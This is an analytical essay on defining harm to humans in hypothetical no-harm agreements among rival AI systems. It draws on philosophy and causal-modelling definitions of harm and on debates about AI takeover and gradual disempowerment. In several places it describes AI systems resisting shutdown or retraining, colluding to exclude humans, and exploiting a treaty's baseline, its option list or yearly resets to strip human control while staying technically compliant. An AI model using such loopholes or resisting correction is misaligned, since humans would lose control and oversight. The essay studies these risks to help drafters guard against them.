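# Choosing the counterfactual baseline that defines harm to humans in AI agreements

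## Agreements among rival AI systems not to harm humans

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that there will be several very capable AI systems with different makers and different goals, none strong enough to subdue the rest. These systems might gain by agreeing to limit what each may do, as rival states do in arms treaties. Their agreement could include a no-harm term, which is a clause that forbids the parties to make humans worse off.

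To apply the clause, someone has to compare the humans' condition with a baseline. The baseline could be their condition on the day the parties signed, the condition they would be in if AI had never existed, or the condition they would most likely have been in if the accused party had not acted as it did. The same conduct can be a grave harm against one baseline and no harm against another, so a party that chooses the baseline can take a great deal from humans and still claim to have complied.

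No agreement of this kind exists among powerful AI systems. Claims about one rest almost entirely on argument or on analogies with law, trade and colonial history. The relevant experiments use artificial agents much simpler than these systems.

An agreement among AI systems not to harm humans protects people who may not be parties to it. A state can retaliate when another state breaks a trade treaty with it, but humans may be too weak to respond to a breach. Enforcement would then fall to the other AI systems, which would have lost nothing. Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that these systems would still have a motive to enforce the agreement. She expects several distinct systems in different jurisdictions, each wanting protection from the others, so if one tried to seize everything, the rest would join humans in stopping it and would be fast enough to succeed. This argument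 covers a seizure by one system, but it is much less clear who would object if all the AI systems grew together at the humans' expense.

### Could such an agreement protect humans?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the most developed argument that law could keep the peace between humans and AI systems. They consider systems strong enough that they might escape human control, but not so strong that they could fight humans without risk. Under present law, such a system is its maker's property. If its goals differ from its maker's, the maker will want to retrain it or switch it off, and the system has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. In one version of their payoffs, each side gets 3,000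 if both hold off and 1,000 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 3,999 and its victim gets nothing. Attacking therefore gains a side 999 if the other holds off and 1,000 if the other attacks, so both attack.

On these payoffs, a promise of decent treatment would not be enough. Suppose humans go on exploiting the AI systems but give back part of the 3,999, say by promising never to shut a system down arbitrarily. The AI systems will accept this only if they get more than the 1,000 that fighting would bring them, and humans will stick to it only if they keep more than the 3,000 they would have by leaving the AI systems alone. No division of 3,999 meets both conditions. If a lone attacker got 5,000 instead, a transfer of 1,500 would meet both, so the result depends on numbers that nobody knows. The promise would also be hard to trust, because keeping it leaves whoever made it worse off,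 and the other side will expect them to drop it once it becomes inconvenient.

As a remedy, Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. In their example of a sale, buyer and seller each get a payoff of 1 when neither can trust the other to perform, and 3 when a court will enforce the bargain. Each deal is small enough for a court to handle, but the gains add up over many deals, and eventually both sides expect to gain more from further trade than from anything they could seize in an attack.

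This supports a no-harm term only indirectly. Salib and Goldstein deny that contract rights would let humans and AI systems credibly promise not to disempower or destroy one another, because the promise is too big for ordinary courts to enforce and no one would be left to sue after a breach. A no-harm term is a similar promise. On their argument, though, AI systems with a stake in continued trade would have a reason not to break it. But their model has only two players, "humans" and "AIs", so it leaves open whether AI systems that had made peace with one another would extend that peace to humans.

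Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI systems would have to fear the precedent if a coalition of them stripped humans of their property. Each member would wonder whether it was next, and others would stop working and investing. He compares this to Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution and take that wealth, but he thinks they don't mainly because total expropriation would destroy trust in property generally. Assadi thinks this protection would hold for humans even if their labour were worth nothing and they lived entirely off their investments.

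Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that the precedent would worry anyone. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn thinks he is a thief. AI systems could likewise honour one another's claims and ignore those of humans without being inconsistent. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They argue that we could be fairly sure the city's human residents would take over, even without knowing how or when.

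The argument behind the analogies is that two AI systems might be able to inspect each other's minds to check that a promise is sincere, or jointly build a third system that both trust. Humans could not take part in either arrangement, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a treacherous one. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a result from their own institute about programs that can read each other's source code. A program called FairBot cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other cooperates with it, and any two FairBots cooperate, even when their code differs. So promises can bind between agents that can tell promise-keepers from promise-breakers. A human cannot check a young AI's promise to be generous once it is powerful, and the AI can see this, much as a used-car salesman can see that a customer knows nothing about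 cars.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay specifically about rival AI systems, reaches a similar conclusion with fewer technical assumptions. It compares humans to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet far more often and understand each other far better. Each finds out what the tribe is doing, and they make a deal that excludes it. A commenter on the essay objects that AI systems would differ in how far they share human interests. Those that partly share them might unite around those interests, as the Allies of the Second World War united around democracy, and the others would form the opposing bloc.

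Much of this dispute depends on how AI systems would learn to trust one another. If they have to judge by conduct, the way one of them treats humans might be evidence of how it will treat the others. They would not need this evidence if they could read each other's minds. Assadi thinks mind-reading will stay imperfect: neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and a party that helps to build a joint enforcer could hide a back door in it. The FairBot theorem concerns programs that can prove things about each other's code, which are very different from networks with billions of parameters. But the hen is a problem for Assadi even if minds stay opaque, because agents who judge by conduct can still decide that conduct towards hens does not count. His argument depends on the line between humans and AI systems being an unnatural place to stop honouring property. That is plausible while the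 two work in the same organisations and use the same courts, but he grants that it is less plausible if a separate and far stronger society of AI systems appears suddenly, as Europeans did in Tasmania.

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that bargains are hard to strike while the balance of power is shifting, since both sides can foresee that the terms will change later. Bargaining models also stop applying once the gap in power is vast; they don't explain why people step on ant-hills. Together, these arguments suggest that an agreement could protect humans as long as AI systems remain entangled with human institutions and not too far ahead of them, but that it would be least reliable when humans needed it most. The arguments rest on models and history, so they don't justify a confident forecast either way. Even if an agreement could protect humans, a party that sincerely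 intends to keep a no-harm term has to know what the term forbids.

### The parts of a no-harm term

The drafters would have to settle at least five things.

- Whom the term protects. It might cover everyone now alive or future people too, and it might protect each person separately or humanity as a whole. A term that protects only the total would allow a party to ruin a small country if everyone else gained enough.
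- What it measures. Income, health and length of life are candidates, and so is the power to decide things.
- The baseline with which the judge compares the measured condition.
- The rule for attributing a loss to a party. Two AI systems may each contribute half of a loss, or either may be ready to cause the whole of it if the other does not.
- The judge. Someone has to establish the facts and, for most baselines, also what would have happened if the facts had been different. If humans cannot follow what the AI systems are doing, the judge may have to be another AI system, and then humans have to trust that one.

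The baseline is easy to overlook because people often say "worse off" without saying compared with what. Suppose a drought cuts a valley's harvest from 100 tonnes to 90. The harvest would have been 70 tonnes without an irrigation system that an AI runs, and 95 if the AI had not diverted some water to cool its own computers. The farmers are worse off than last year, better off than they would be without the AI, and worse off than they would be if it had left the water alone. If the AI promised not to make the farmers worse off, further measurement of the harvest will not show whether it broke the promise, because the promise did not specify a baseline.

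The comparisons also differ in how anyone could check them. Last year's 100 tonnes is a recorded figure, while the 70 and the 95 are counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Checking those claims requires a model of the valley's water, and the AI under suspicion may well have the best one. Formal definitions of harm in philosophy and computer science also have to specify what an outcome is compared with, and they do so in different ways.

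### Disempowerment and welfare

A no-harm term that measures welfare would do for many purposes, but it would miss the loss of people's influence over economies and states. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes at length how this loss could happen without any AI system planning a takeover. People steer economies and states partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying to, because economies and states depend on their work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so an economy that stopped serving people would soon run short of workers and customers. If AI systems do the work instead, people lose that unintended influence. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Losses in one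 area then speed up losses in another, because economic power brings political influence, which in turn protects economic power.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, that process ends with humans who are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", whom they call disempowered. They distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Under relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may grow richer through investments or state payments, while AI systems control a growing share of resources and decisions.

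A no-harm term needs a word for the loss of human control as well as for the end point of that loss. Human control here means how far humans can still steer resources, institutions and decisions, including those that affect the AI systems. Disempowerment is a large and lasting loss of human control, whether or not material welfare falls.

Control and welfare can easily move in opposite directions. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, which argues for giving AI systems property and contract rights because of the growth they would bring, suggests that people in 2100 may look back on those of 2025 as people in 1975 looked back on those of 1800. If so, welfare would rise enormously, but it would still be unclear who was making the decisions. Secure property rights would not guarantee that humans kept control either. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader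 asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether humans keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. (Humans could have a comparative advantage in some task even if AI systems were better at every task, because the AI systems' time would be worth more elsewhere.) Assadi's investors, who no longer work, would have lost that kind of bargaining power. Even if nobody stole from them and their holdings grew, the AI systems' holdings could grow much faster, leaving the investors with very little say in the world.

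Whether anything like this will happen is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques such scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while humans gradually lose influence. But the distinction between control and welfare does not depend on the forecast. A drafter who wants to protect people against both kinds of loss has to write both into the term.

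### An example with two AI systems

In a hypothetical example, two AI systems, A and B, sign an agreement not to harm humans. At signing, humans hold 60 of 100 units of control, A and B hold 20 each, and an index of human welfare stands at 100. Ten years later, humans hold 20 units, A and B hold 40 each, and the welfare index has risen to 300. Whether A has harmed humans depends on the baseline used for comparison.

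The answer requires figures for each condition a judge might compare the outcome with. The status quo baseline is the humans' condition at a stated date, here the date of signing. The no-AI baseline is their condition if the AI systems had never existed or never acted. The plausible-alternative baseline is their condition if A had refrained and everyone else had responded as expected, so in this example B expands anyway. The joint-compliance baseline is their condition if every party had kept the agreement, so neither A nor B expands.

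| Condition | Human control | Human welfare | Loss of control in the actual outcome | Loss of welfare in the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome after ten years | 20 | 300 | – | – |
| Status quo: at signing | 60 | 100 | 40 | none |
| No AI | 100 | 120 | 80 | none |
| Plausible alternative: A refrains, B expands | 15 | 250 | none | none |
| Joint compliance: both refrain | 60 | 150 | 40 | none |

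If the term measures welfare, A has done no harm on any of the four comparisons, because human welfare is 300 and the highest figure in any other row is 250. This is true even though humans' share of control has fallen from a majority to a fifth.

If the term measures control, the size of the loss depends on the baseline. Humans have lost 40 units compared with the status quo on the day of signing, and 80 compared with a world without AI, where they would hold all 100. Compared with joint compliance, they have also lost 40, because in this example control stays where it was if both systems hold back. If the agreement allowed each system some growth, the status quo and joint compliance baselines would give different results. They already do for welfare, since ten years of restraint would have raised human welfare from 100 to 150.

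Humans lose nothing compared with the plausible alternative. If A had refrained, B would have expanded further and humans would have ended with 15 units, so on these figures A can correctly say that its expansion left them with 5 more.

The example is simpler than any real case would be. It represents human control as a single number, but there is no accepted way to measure human control yet, and Kulveit and colleagues list estimating the degree of disempowerment among the research still needed. It also gives exact values for three worlds that no one could observe. A real judge would have the actual outcome and a record of the day the agreement was signed, and everything else would be disputed.

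## Where the baseline enters a definition of harm

The most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, requires a comparison that a judge could not observe. It holds that an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives a stricter version, in which an event harms a person overall if and only if they are better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than they are as a result of the event. A possible world is a complete way that things could have gone. The closest one differs as little as possible from what happened, apart from leaving out the event.

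A drafter needs to distinguish overall harm from harm in one respect. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* describes a football player who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal and earns a bonus for the goal. She may be better off overall, but she has been harmed in one respect. In the example of systems A and B, human control fell from 60 units to 20 while human welfare rose from 100 to 300. If the no-harm term forbids only overall harm, a judge has to decide how much welfare makes up for a unit of lost control, and A will argue for a rate that favors it. If the term forbids harm with respect to control, the judge doesn't have to weigh welfare against control.

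Petersen (2020), in *Harm and Criminalization*, points out that the question "worse off than what?" arises in the same way whether harm means a loss of well-being or a loss of autonomy. He considers comparisons with how the person fared before, with what is normal for human beings, and with how the person would have fared otherwise. He prefers the last, though he grants that it has problems too. For example, if a man breaks one of your fingers, and somebody else would have broken all ten if he hadn't, the counterfactual account implies that he has not harmed you. Petersen suspects that philosophers have neglected the baseline because the most obvious harms count as harms on almost any of them. Whether a gradual transfer of control to AI systems counts as harm would depend more on which baseline is chosen.

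### Which alternative counts

"Without it" can mean several things. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) sets out the philosopher Alastair Norcross's argument that none of the obvious meanings works.

One possible baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Norcross imagines a desk with a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99, that control a victim's pain. Button 0 causes none, and button 99 causes slightly less than the maximum. If nobody presses a button within thirty seconds, the victim suffers the maximum. A visitor presses 99. The victim is better off than if she had sat still or never entered the room, so she has benefited him on either reading of the baseline. Norcross thinks this conclusion is plainly wrong because she could have pressed 0, but Eggleston disagrees.

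Hanna instead uses the closest possible world as the baseline, and Eggleston finds Norcross's counterexample convincing against this baseline. A basketball coach with a violent temper chokes someone who has irritated him. He has been taking anger-management classes, and if he hadn't choked her, he would have assaulted her even more violently. The choking therefore counts as a benefit to her. This happens more often with more malevolent agents, because what they would otherwise have done is worse. In an agreement among AI systems, this baseline would reward the wrong parties. A system that would otherwise have seized everything could seize half and count as the humans' benefactor, while a system that took a tenth, and would otherwise have taken nothing, would be in breach.

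Norcross concludes that the only facts about whether an act harmed someone are comparisons, such as that it left the person worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another. When people say that an act harmed someone, the appropriate alternative depends on the context of the conversation, largely on what the speakers have in mind. In his example, a father writes a will that leaves his son half of the estate. The son would have inherited all of it without a will, but he has behaved badly and deserves none of it. People discussing the son's plans for the whole estate can truly say that the will harmed him, while people discussing how little he deserves can truly say that it benefited him.

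Eggleston objects that, on Norcross's view, a speaker could truthfully say, "Yesterday I correctly called that act a harm, but it was not a harm", without having learned anything new. He thinks that ordinary life and the law of civil wrongs need a definite answer. His objection would be serious for a no-harm term that named no alternative, since the accused party and the humans could each judge the act against a different alternative and both be right. But a treaty can state the alternative in writing, which a conversation usually doesn't do. Norcross's view then allows a definite verdict, and the dispute is over which alternative the treaty should name.

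An agreement could state in a single clause that the baseline is how the person would have fared if the agent had done nothing to them. Immerman proposes this baseline in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, and counts conduct as harmful when it leaves the person worse off than that. Johansson and Risberg reply in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that this fails when an agent performs several actions at the same time. A capable AI system would nearly always be doing so. It might run a region's power grid, set its insurance prices and lobby its parliament in the same hour. If "nothing" means that the system stops everything, the baseline includes a blackout, and the lobbying looks harmless because people are still better off than they would be without power.

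Some philosophers would abandon the concept of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes Ben Bradley, who calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and thinks better-behaved notions should replace it. Bradley found two problems especially serious. One is preemption, in which one cause brings about a loss that a second cause would otherwise have brought about. The other is that the counterfactual account cannot distinguish harming someone from merely failing to benefit them. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Justin Klocksiem replies that the comparison depends on context, as all statements about what would have happened do. Bradley's advice and Klocksiem's defence lead drafters to much the same practice, because the text has to specify the comparison whether or not it keeps the word "harm".

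### Harm relative to a default action

Computer scientists who wanted machines to avoid harm had to specify it too. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual comparative account into a formula by adding a default action, which is the action with which the agent's actual action is compared. For outcomes that take separate values, such as recovery and death, the formula is:

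h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

- h is the amount of harm.
- a is what the agent did, x is the set of circumstances that the agent's action could not affect, and y is the outcome that followed.
- ā is the default action, and Y(ā) is the outcome that would have followed it.
- y′ stands for each value that this other outcome could have had, and the sum Σ runs over all of them.
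- P is the probability of y′, given everything that actually happened.
- M is the causal model from which that probability comes.
- U is the affected person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for that person.
- The term max{0, …} counts only the cases in which the person would have done better under the default action. Cases in which they would have done worse go into a separate sum, for benefit.

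Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, so anyone who looks only at recovery rates will be indifferent between them.

Suppose the default action is no treatment, and recovery is worth 1 and death 0. The 20 patients who die after treatment 1 would all have died without it, so its expected harm is 0. The model assumes that the allergy is unrelated to a person's natural ability to survive the disease, so half of the 20 who die after treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, and its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which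 is 0.3 for both treatments. Treatment 1 saves 30 patients and kills none, while treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10.

The same model gives the expected harm for any other choice of default:

| What the doctor does | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

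The patients and the drugs are the same in every column, but treatment 1 is harmless in one column and in another deprives sixteen patients in a hundred of a recovery they would otherwise have had.

The figures also depend on the causal model. If the allergy affected only people who would have died of the disease anyway, treatment 2 would do no harm compared with no treatment. If it affected only people who would have recovered anyway, the expected harm would be 0.2. In both cases, a clinical trial would show 50% recovery without treatment and 80% with it, because no patient can be both treated and untreated. Doctors can at least study allergies separately, but a judge under an agreement among AI systems would have one human population and one history, with no untreated group.

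Richens and colleagues propose that an agent multiply harm by a weight, λ, representing its aversion to harm, and subtract the result from the person's utility. They tested this on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, with a dose of zero as the default. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. A dose slightly below the usual optimum cut expected harm by 90% and the benefit to symptoms by only 2%. So the formula can guide a decision when there is good data and an obvious default.

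They also prove that an agent that scores only actions and outcomes, without considering what would have happened otherwise, will do needless harm after certain changes in its environment. The theorem defines "needless harm" relative to a chosen default action. The result therefore seems to count against no-harm terms that simply set a target for human welfare, but only for someone who accepts that default.

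### Harm relative to a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use a default utility, a level of well-being below which a person can count as harmed, whatever the agent was supposed to do. An act harms a person if it meets conditions H1 and H2, and strictly harms them if it also meets H3.

- H1: the person's utility in the actual outcome is below the default utility.
- H2: there is an alternative act such that the agent's doing what it did, rather than the alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than one in which the person has higher utility.
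- H3: the person's actual utility is no higher than it would in fact have been if the agent had chosen that alternative.

H2 and H3 look alike but can give different verdicts on the same act, because "caused" has a technical meaning in H2. To test for causation under H2, a judge may change the agent's act while holding some other facts as they actually were, which lets the definition deal with preemption. Under H3, the judge changes the act and lets everything else follow from that change.

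H1 is meant to separate harming from failing to benefit. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the counterfactual comparative account Batman has harmed him, which sounds absurd. Beckers and colleagues set Robin's default utility at his utility without the clubs. His actual utility isn't below that default, so H1 fails and there is no harm. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a set at the start of every season, the default plausibly includes the clubs, and in that case Batman does harm him.

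In their other example, Batman considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. In the United States, waiters depend on tips and nearly always receive them, so the default utility is that of a waiter who gets a tip, and Batman has harmed the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is the utility of a waiter who gets none, so Batman has not harmed him. The act, its effects and the waiter's preferences can be the same in both countries. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility a merit and deliberately give no general method for choosing the default.

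The waiter example is a worrying precedent for a no-harm term because its default comes from what people are used to. If humans became used to having little say over how AI systems allocate energy or land, an AI system that denied them a say would not count as harming them, just as a diner who leaves no tip in Europe does not count as harming the waiter. The agreement would have to state the expected level of human control in its text, because what people are used to may decline along with the control they have.

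### Who lists the alternatives?

Both definitions also need a list of actions the agent could have taken. Beckers and colleagues show why this list matters with the example of an autonomous car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway and would hit it in 8 seconds. The car's makers have adopted a standard that gives a driver 10 seconds to take over, so the software doesn't alert the driver, Bob. Instead, it steers into the safety fence, which hurts Bob less badly than the collision would have. Bob complains that the car harmed him.

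Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary vehicle, and the default utility is 1. The maker has given the software two options, to steer into the fence or to do nothing. H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 also holds because, if we keep fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary vehicle and remove the steering into the fence, Bob is unhurt. But if the software had done nothing, the car would have hit the vehicle and Bob's utility would have been 0, so H3 fails. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the maker can say the harm was justified because the alternative was worse.

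The third option on Bob's list is to alert him. He claims he would then have swerved into the oncoming lane and back, unhurt. If he is right, his utility under that option is 1, so H3 holds and the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the maker agree about the fence, the injury and the default utility. Beckers and colleagues don't try to decide between them, and say only that their definition makes it possible to state the disagreement precisely.

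They find the same problem in a rescue. Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast river by the arm, breaking the arm. If the only alternative was to let her drown, Veronica did no harm. If Veronica could have saved her without breaking her arm, the verdict depends on whether the default utility is that of being alive or of being alive and uninjured. They also describe a hospital whose software is more accurate than doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour. The patient dies, and the family compares this outcome with what would have happened if a human doctor had made the diagnosis. The hospital wants to consider only what could have happened under its policy of using the software, which was the best policy available.

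The example of systems A and B can be made to match the car case almost exactly. Suppose that their agreement sets the default utility at 60 units of human control, the level at signing, and that A lists two options, expanding (as it did) and refraining. Humans ended with 20 units, so H1 holds. If B's holdings are fixed at the 40 units it actually reached and A stays at its original 20, humans have 40, so H2 holds. But if A had actually refrained, B would have expanded further and humans would have had 15, so H3 fails. A has therefore harmed humans without strictly harming them, and can offer the same excuse as the car maker. Suppose the humans' representative then adds a third option, in which A refrains and also helps to restrain B. If that would have left humans with 50 units, A has strictly harmed them. Under the formula of Richens and colleagues, with control in place of utility, A's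 harm is 0 if the default action is to refrain and 30 if it is to refrain and help restrain B.

So whoever lists the alternatives can decide the verdict without disputing any facts about what happened. The car maker argued in court for a short list, which accurately described what the car could do because the company had built it with only two options for such an emergency. An AI system might likewise give up its ability to cooperate with human regulators, or never develop it, and later claim truthfully that cooperating was not among its options.

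Bob knew enough about driving to propose an alternative, but humans dealing with far more capable systems might not be able to name the options those systems passed over. A judge can't consider an option that nobody mentions. This argument is based on the structure of the definitions, not on a finding about any real system, but it suggests that an agreement should either fix the list of options in advance or let humans, and perhaps rival AI systems, add to it afterwards.

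If everyone can add to the list, H2 would hold for nearly everyone below the default utility, because a very capable system could almost always have done something that would have made them better off. Richens and colleagues give an example. Alice has no obligation to give Bob her golf clubs, and keeps them. Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. If the default utility is high enough for Eve's robbery to count as a harm, then Alice has also harmed Bob by not giving him the clubs. In a treaty, every AI system that could have prevented a loss might be in breach alongside the one that caused it. This amounts to a duty to rescue, which some drafters may want, but they should be aware that they are including it.

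Beckers and colleagues' companion account, which measures the amount of harm, goes further in this direction. According to Richens and colleagues, it compares each outcome with the best that any available action would have achieved. Treatment 1 then counts as harmful because some of the patients who died after it, the sixteen in a hundred in the right-hand column of the table, would have survived with treatment 2. Doctors don't usually call a drug harmful just because another drug would have suited certain patients better.

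### Default actions and default utilities in a treaty

Beckers and colleagues object that, under the formula of Richens and colleagues, an agent that performs the default action can never do harm. If a and ā are the same, the two utilities cancel, which is why the diagonal of the treatment table contains only zeros. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient who then has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. The obvious default is to follow the clinical guidelines, which the doctor did, so the formula gives zero harm even though the doctor clearly harmed the patient.

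Richens and colleagues call this a misconception. They claim only that an action does no harm compared with itself, which is trivially true. A default action in their sense is a point of comparison and carries no moral approval. Comparing the drug with no drug reveals the harm it did to the patient, and comparing the doctor's actions with the guidelines shows whether she was negligent. A doctor with a duty to treat a dying patient has a different default from a bystander, so failing to treat the patient counts as harm for the doctor but not for the bystander.

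The reply works for an analyst who can ask a new question whenever the old one proves unhelpful. It works less well for a treaty, where the drafters or a judge must choose one comparison and a party's liability depends on that choice. If the drafters name a default action, that action becomes a safe harbour. Suppose they choose "ordinary commercial practice", which includes lobbying and replacing human staff with cheaper AI labour. Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose control of economies and states through such steps, without anyone planning it. The measured harm would then be zero, because every party would have performed its default action.

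A default utility closes that gap because it refers to the humans' condition and does not excuse customary conduct. But it misses harms that leave people at or above the default. Richens and colleagues imagine that Bob has $1, Alice steals some amount K from him by hacking his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him K. Bob ends with $1. If that is his default, H1 fails and the theft does not count as harm. For it to count, the default would have to be above $1, which is more than Bob had to begin with. For the harm to equal K, the default would have to be at least 1 + K, so it would have to rise with the size of the theft. Under an agreement that measured welfare, one system could take control of a country's institutions without this counting as harm, as long as growth or aid from another system kept the people above the default. If the agreement measured control instead and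 set the default at 40 units when humans held 60, the parties could take 20 units without this counting as harm.

The two defaults also require different work from a judge. With a default action, the judge has to work out what condition humans would have been in if the party had performed it. The answer is an amount, which can guide compensation. With a default utility, the judge can begin by measuring how humans are doing, and can dismiss the case if they are above the default. If they are below it, H2 requires a counterfactual comparison. Beckers and colleagues needed H2 because some operations can give only temporary relief, and it would be odd to call a successful one harmful because the patient is still below the default of full health. Similarly, an AI system that fed people after an earthquake would violate a no-harm term without H2 if those people remained poorer than the agreement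 required.

Deciding whether H2 holds is also computationally intractable in general, since the judge may have to check every combination of an option and a set of facts to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect that cases will involve few variables in practice. Richens and colleagues doubt it, because even their model of a single drug doesn't fit that description, given its continuous range of doses. A model of how two AI systems affected the control of a whole economy would be far larger. An agreement could specify a simplified model in advance, but then the parties would bargain over the model as well as the default.

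The accused system may know better than anyone else what its alternatives would have led to, but its behaviour won't reveal what it believes about them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that when an AI competently chooses its actions by consulting an internal model of the world, an observer who sees only its decisions and their effects cannot infer how harmful the AI believes those decisions to be. In one of the paper's examples, a medical AI has learned exactly what each of two treatments does to its patients. Some new patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models fit everything the AI has done so far, yet favour opposite treatments for these new patients. The AI's past behaviour narrows the range of possible beliefs somewhat, but not enough to rule out either treatment.

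The result is a theorem about idealised agents, so it doesn't show how often real systems would be this opaque. But it applies to a no-harm term that excuses a party for honestly misjudging the alternatives. A long record of good conduct would not establish that the misjudgement was honest. The judge would need some access to the system's internal workings, or a term that made the party liable regardless of what it believed.

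## The status quo as the baseline

A judge who compares the humans' condition today with their condition on a stated date doesn't need to know what an accused system believed, or what would have happened if it had acted differently. This comparison uses the status quo baseline. If C₀ is the humans' condition on the stated date and Cₜ is their condition when the judge decides, then:

loss = max{0, C₀ − Cₜ}

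In the example of systems A and B, the loss is 40 units of control, and the judge can calculate it without working out how B would have reacted if A had held back.

The main advantage of this baseline is that people can observe and record it. The parties can also settle C₀ at signing, before a dispute gives either side a reason to distort it, much as a landlord and a tenant photograph a flat before the tenant moves in. An inventory attached to the agreement might list who owns land and data centres, which public offices only humans may hold, and who can switch off which systems. The inventory would help only with what it covered. If the drafters left out who sets electricity prices, humans could not later use it to prove that they had lost their say over those prices. It would probably also miss the gradual losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

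The status quo baseline has several versions, and the same events can count as harm under one but not under another. The baseline can protect a level, such as an amount of income or territory, or a share, such as a proportion of all wealth or decisions. Its stated date can stay fixed at signing or move forward at intervals.

### Levels and shares

Suppose humans start with 60 of 100 units of wealth and AI systems with 40. Human wealth grows by 1% a year and AI wealth by 20%.

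| Years after signing | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 66 | 248 | 21% |
| 20 | 73 | 1,534 | 5% |
| 30 | 81 | 9,495 | 0.8% |

The clause is never breached if it protects the level of human wealth, which is 35% higher after thirty years than at signing. But humans' share of wealth falls to 56% in the first year, so if the clause protects that share, the loss begins then.

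A level is a poor guide to control, because whether people can outvote or outbid others depends on what the others have. A shareholder with 60 of a company's 100 shares can decide its policy alone. If the company issues 200 new shares to other people, she keeps her 60 shares but has only a fifth of the votes. (The units of control in the example of A and B work like votes, since they always add up to 100.) Even a clause about living standards can't just protect a sum of money, because the same sum will buy less if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy.

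A baseline set as a share of wealth also has defects. If AI systems built an economy on the Moon from materials that nobody was using, the human share of all wealth would fall although nobody on Earth had lost anything, at least until the owners of that economy used it to take what humans had. To keep the human share at 60%, the AI systems would have to hand over three-fifths of whatever they made, and they might well refuse to sign such an agreement. A war that destroyed half of everyone's wealth would cut human wealth from 60 units to 30 but leave the human share at 60%. It seems best to protect income, food and health as levels, and votes and ownership as shares. A judge should test each one separately, so that a gain in one can't cancel a loss in another.

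### Losses by small steps

Drafters have good reasons to update a baseline. Fifty years after signing, many of the people whose condition it records will have died, and some of its entries, such as the number of human loan officers, will no longer matter. A yearly reset also leaves fewer possible causes to check when conditions change, because less can happen in one year than in fifty.

But suppose the agreement resets the baseline every year and tolerates a fall of up to 5 units to allow for measurement errors. A breach then requires Cₜ₋₁ − Cₜ > 5. The AI systems take 4 units a year.

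| Year | Human control | Loss since the previous year | Loss since signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | – | – |
| 1 | 56 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 52 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 40 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 40 |

Human control falls from 60 units to 20 in a decade without a breach in any year. If the baseline were fixed at signing, a judge applying the same tolerance would find a breach in the second year. A tolerance of d permits a total loss of n × d over n resets. AI systems that took the full 5 units each year would bring humans down to 20 in eight years and to zero in twelve. If A and B each had their own tolerance of 5 and each took 4 units a year, humans would be down to 20 after five years.

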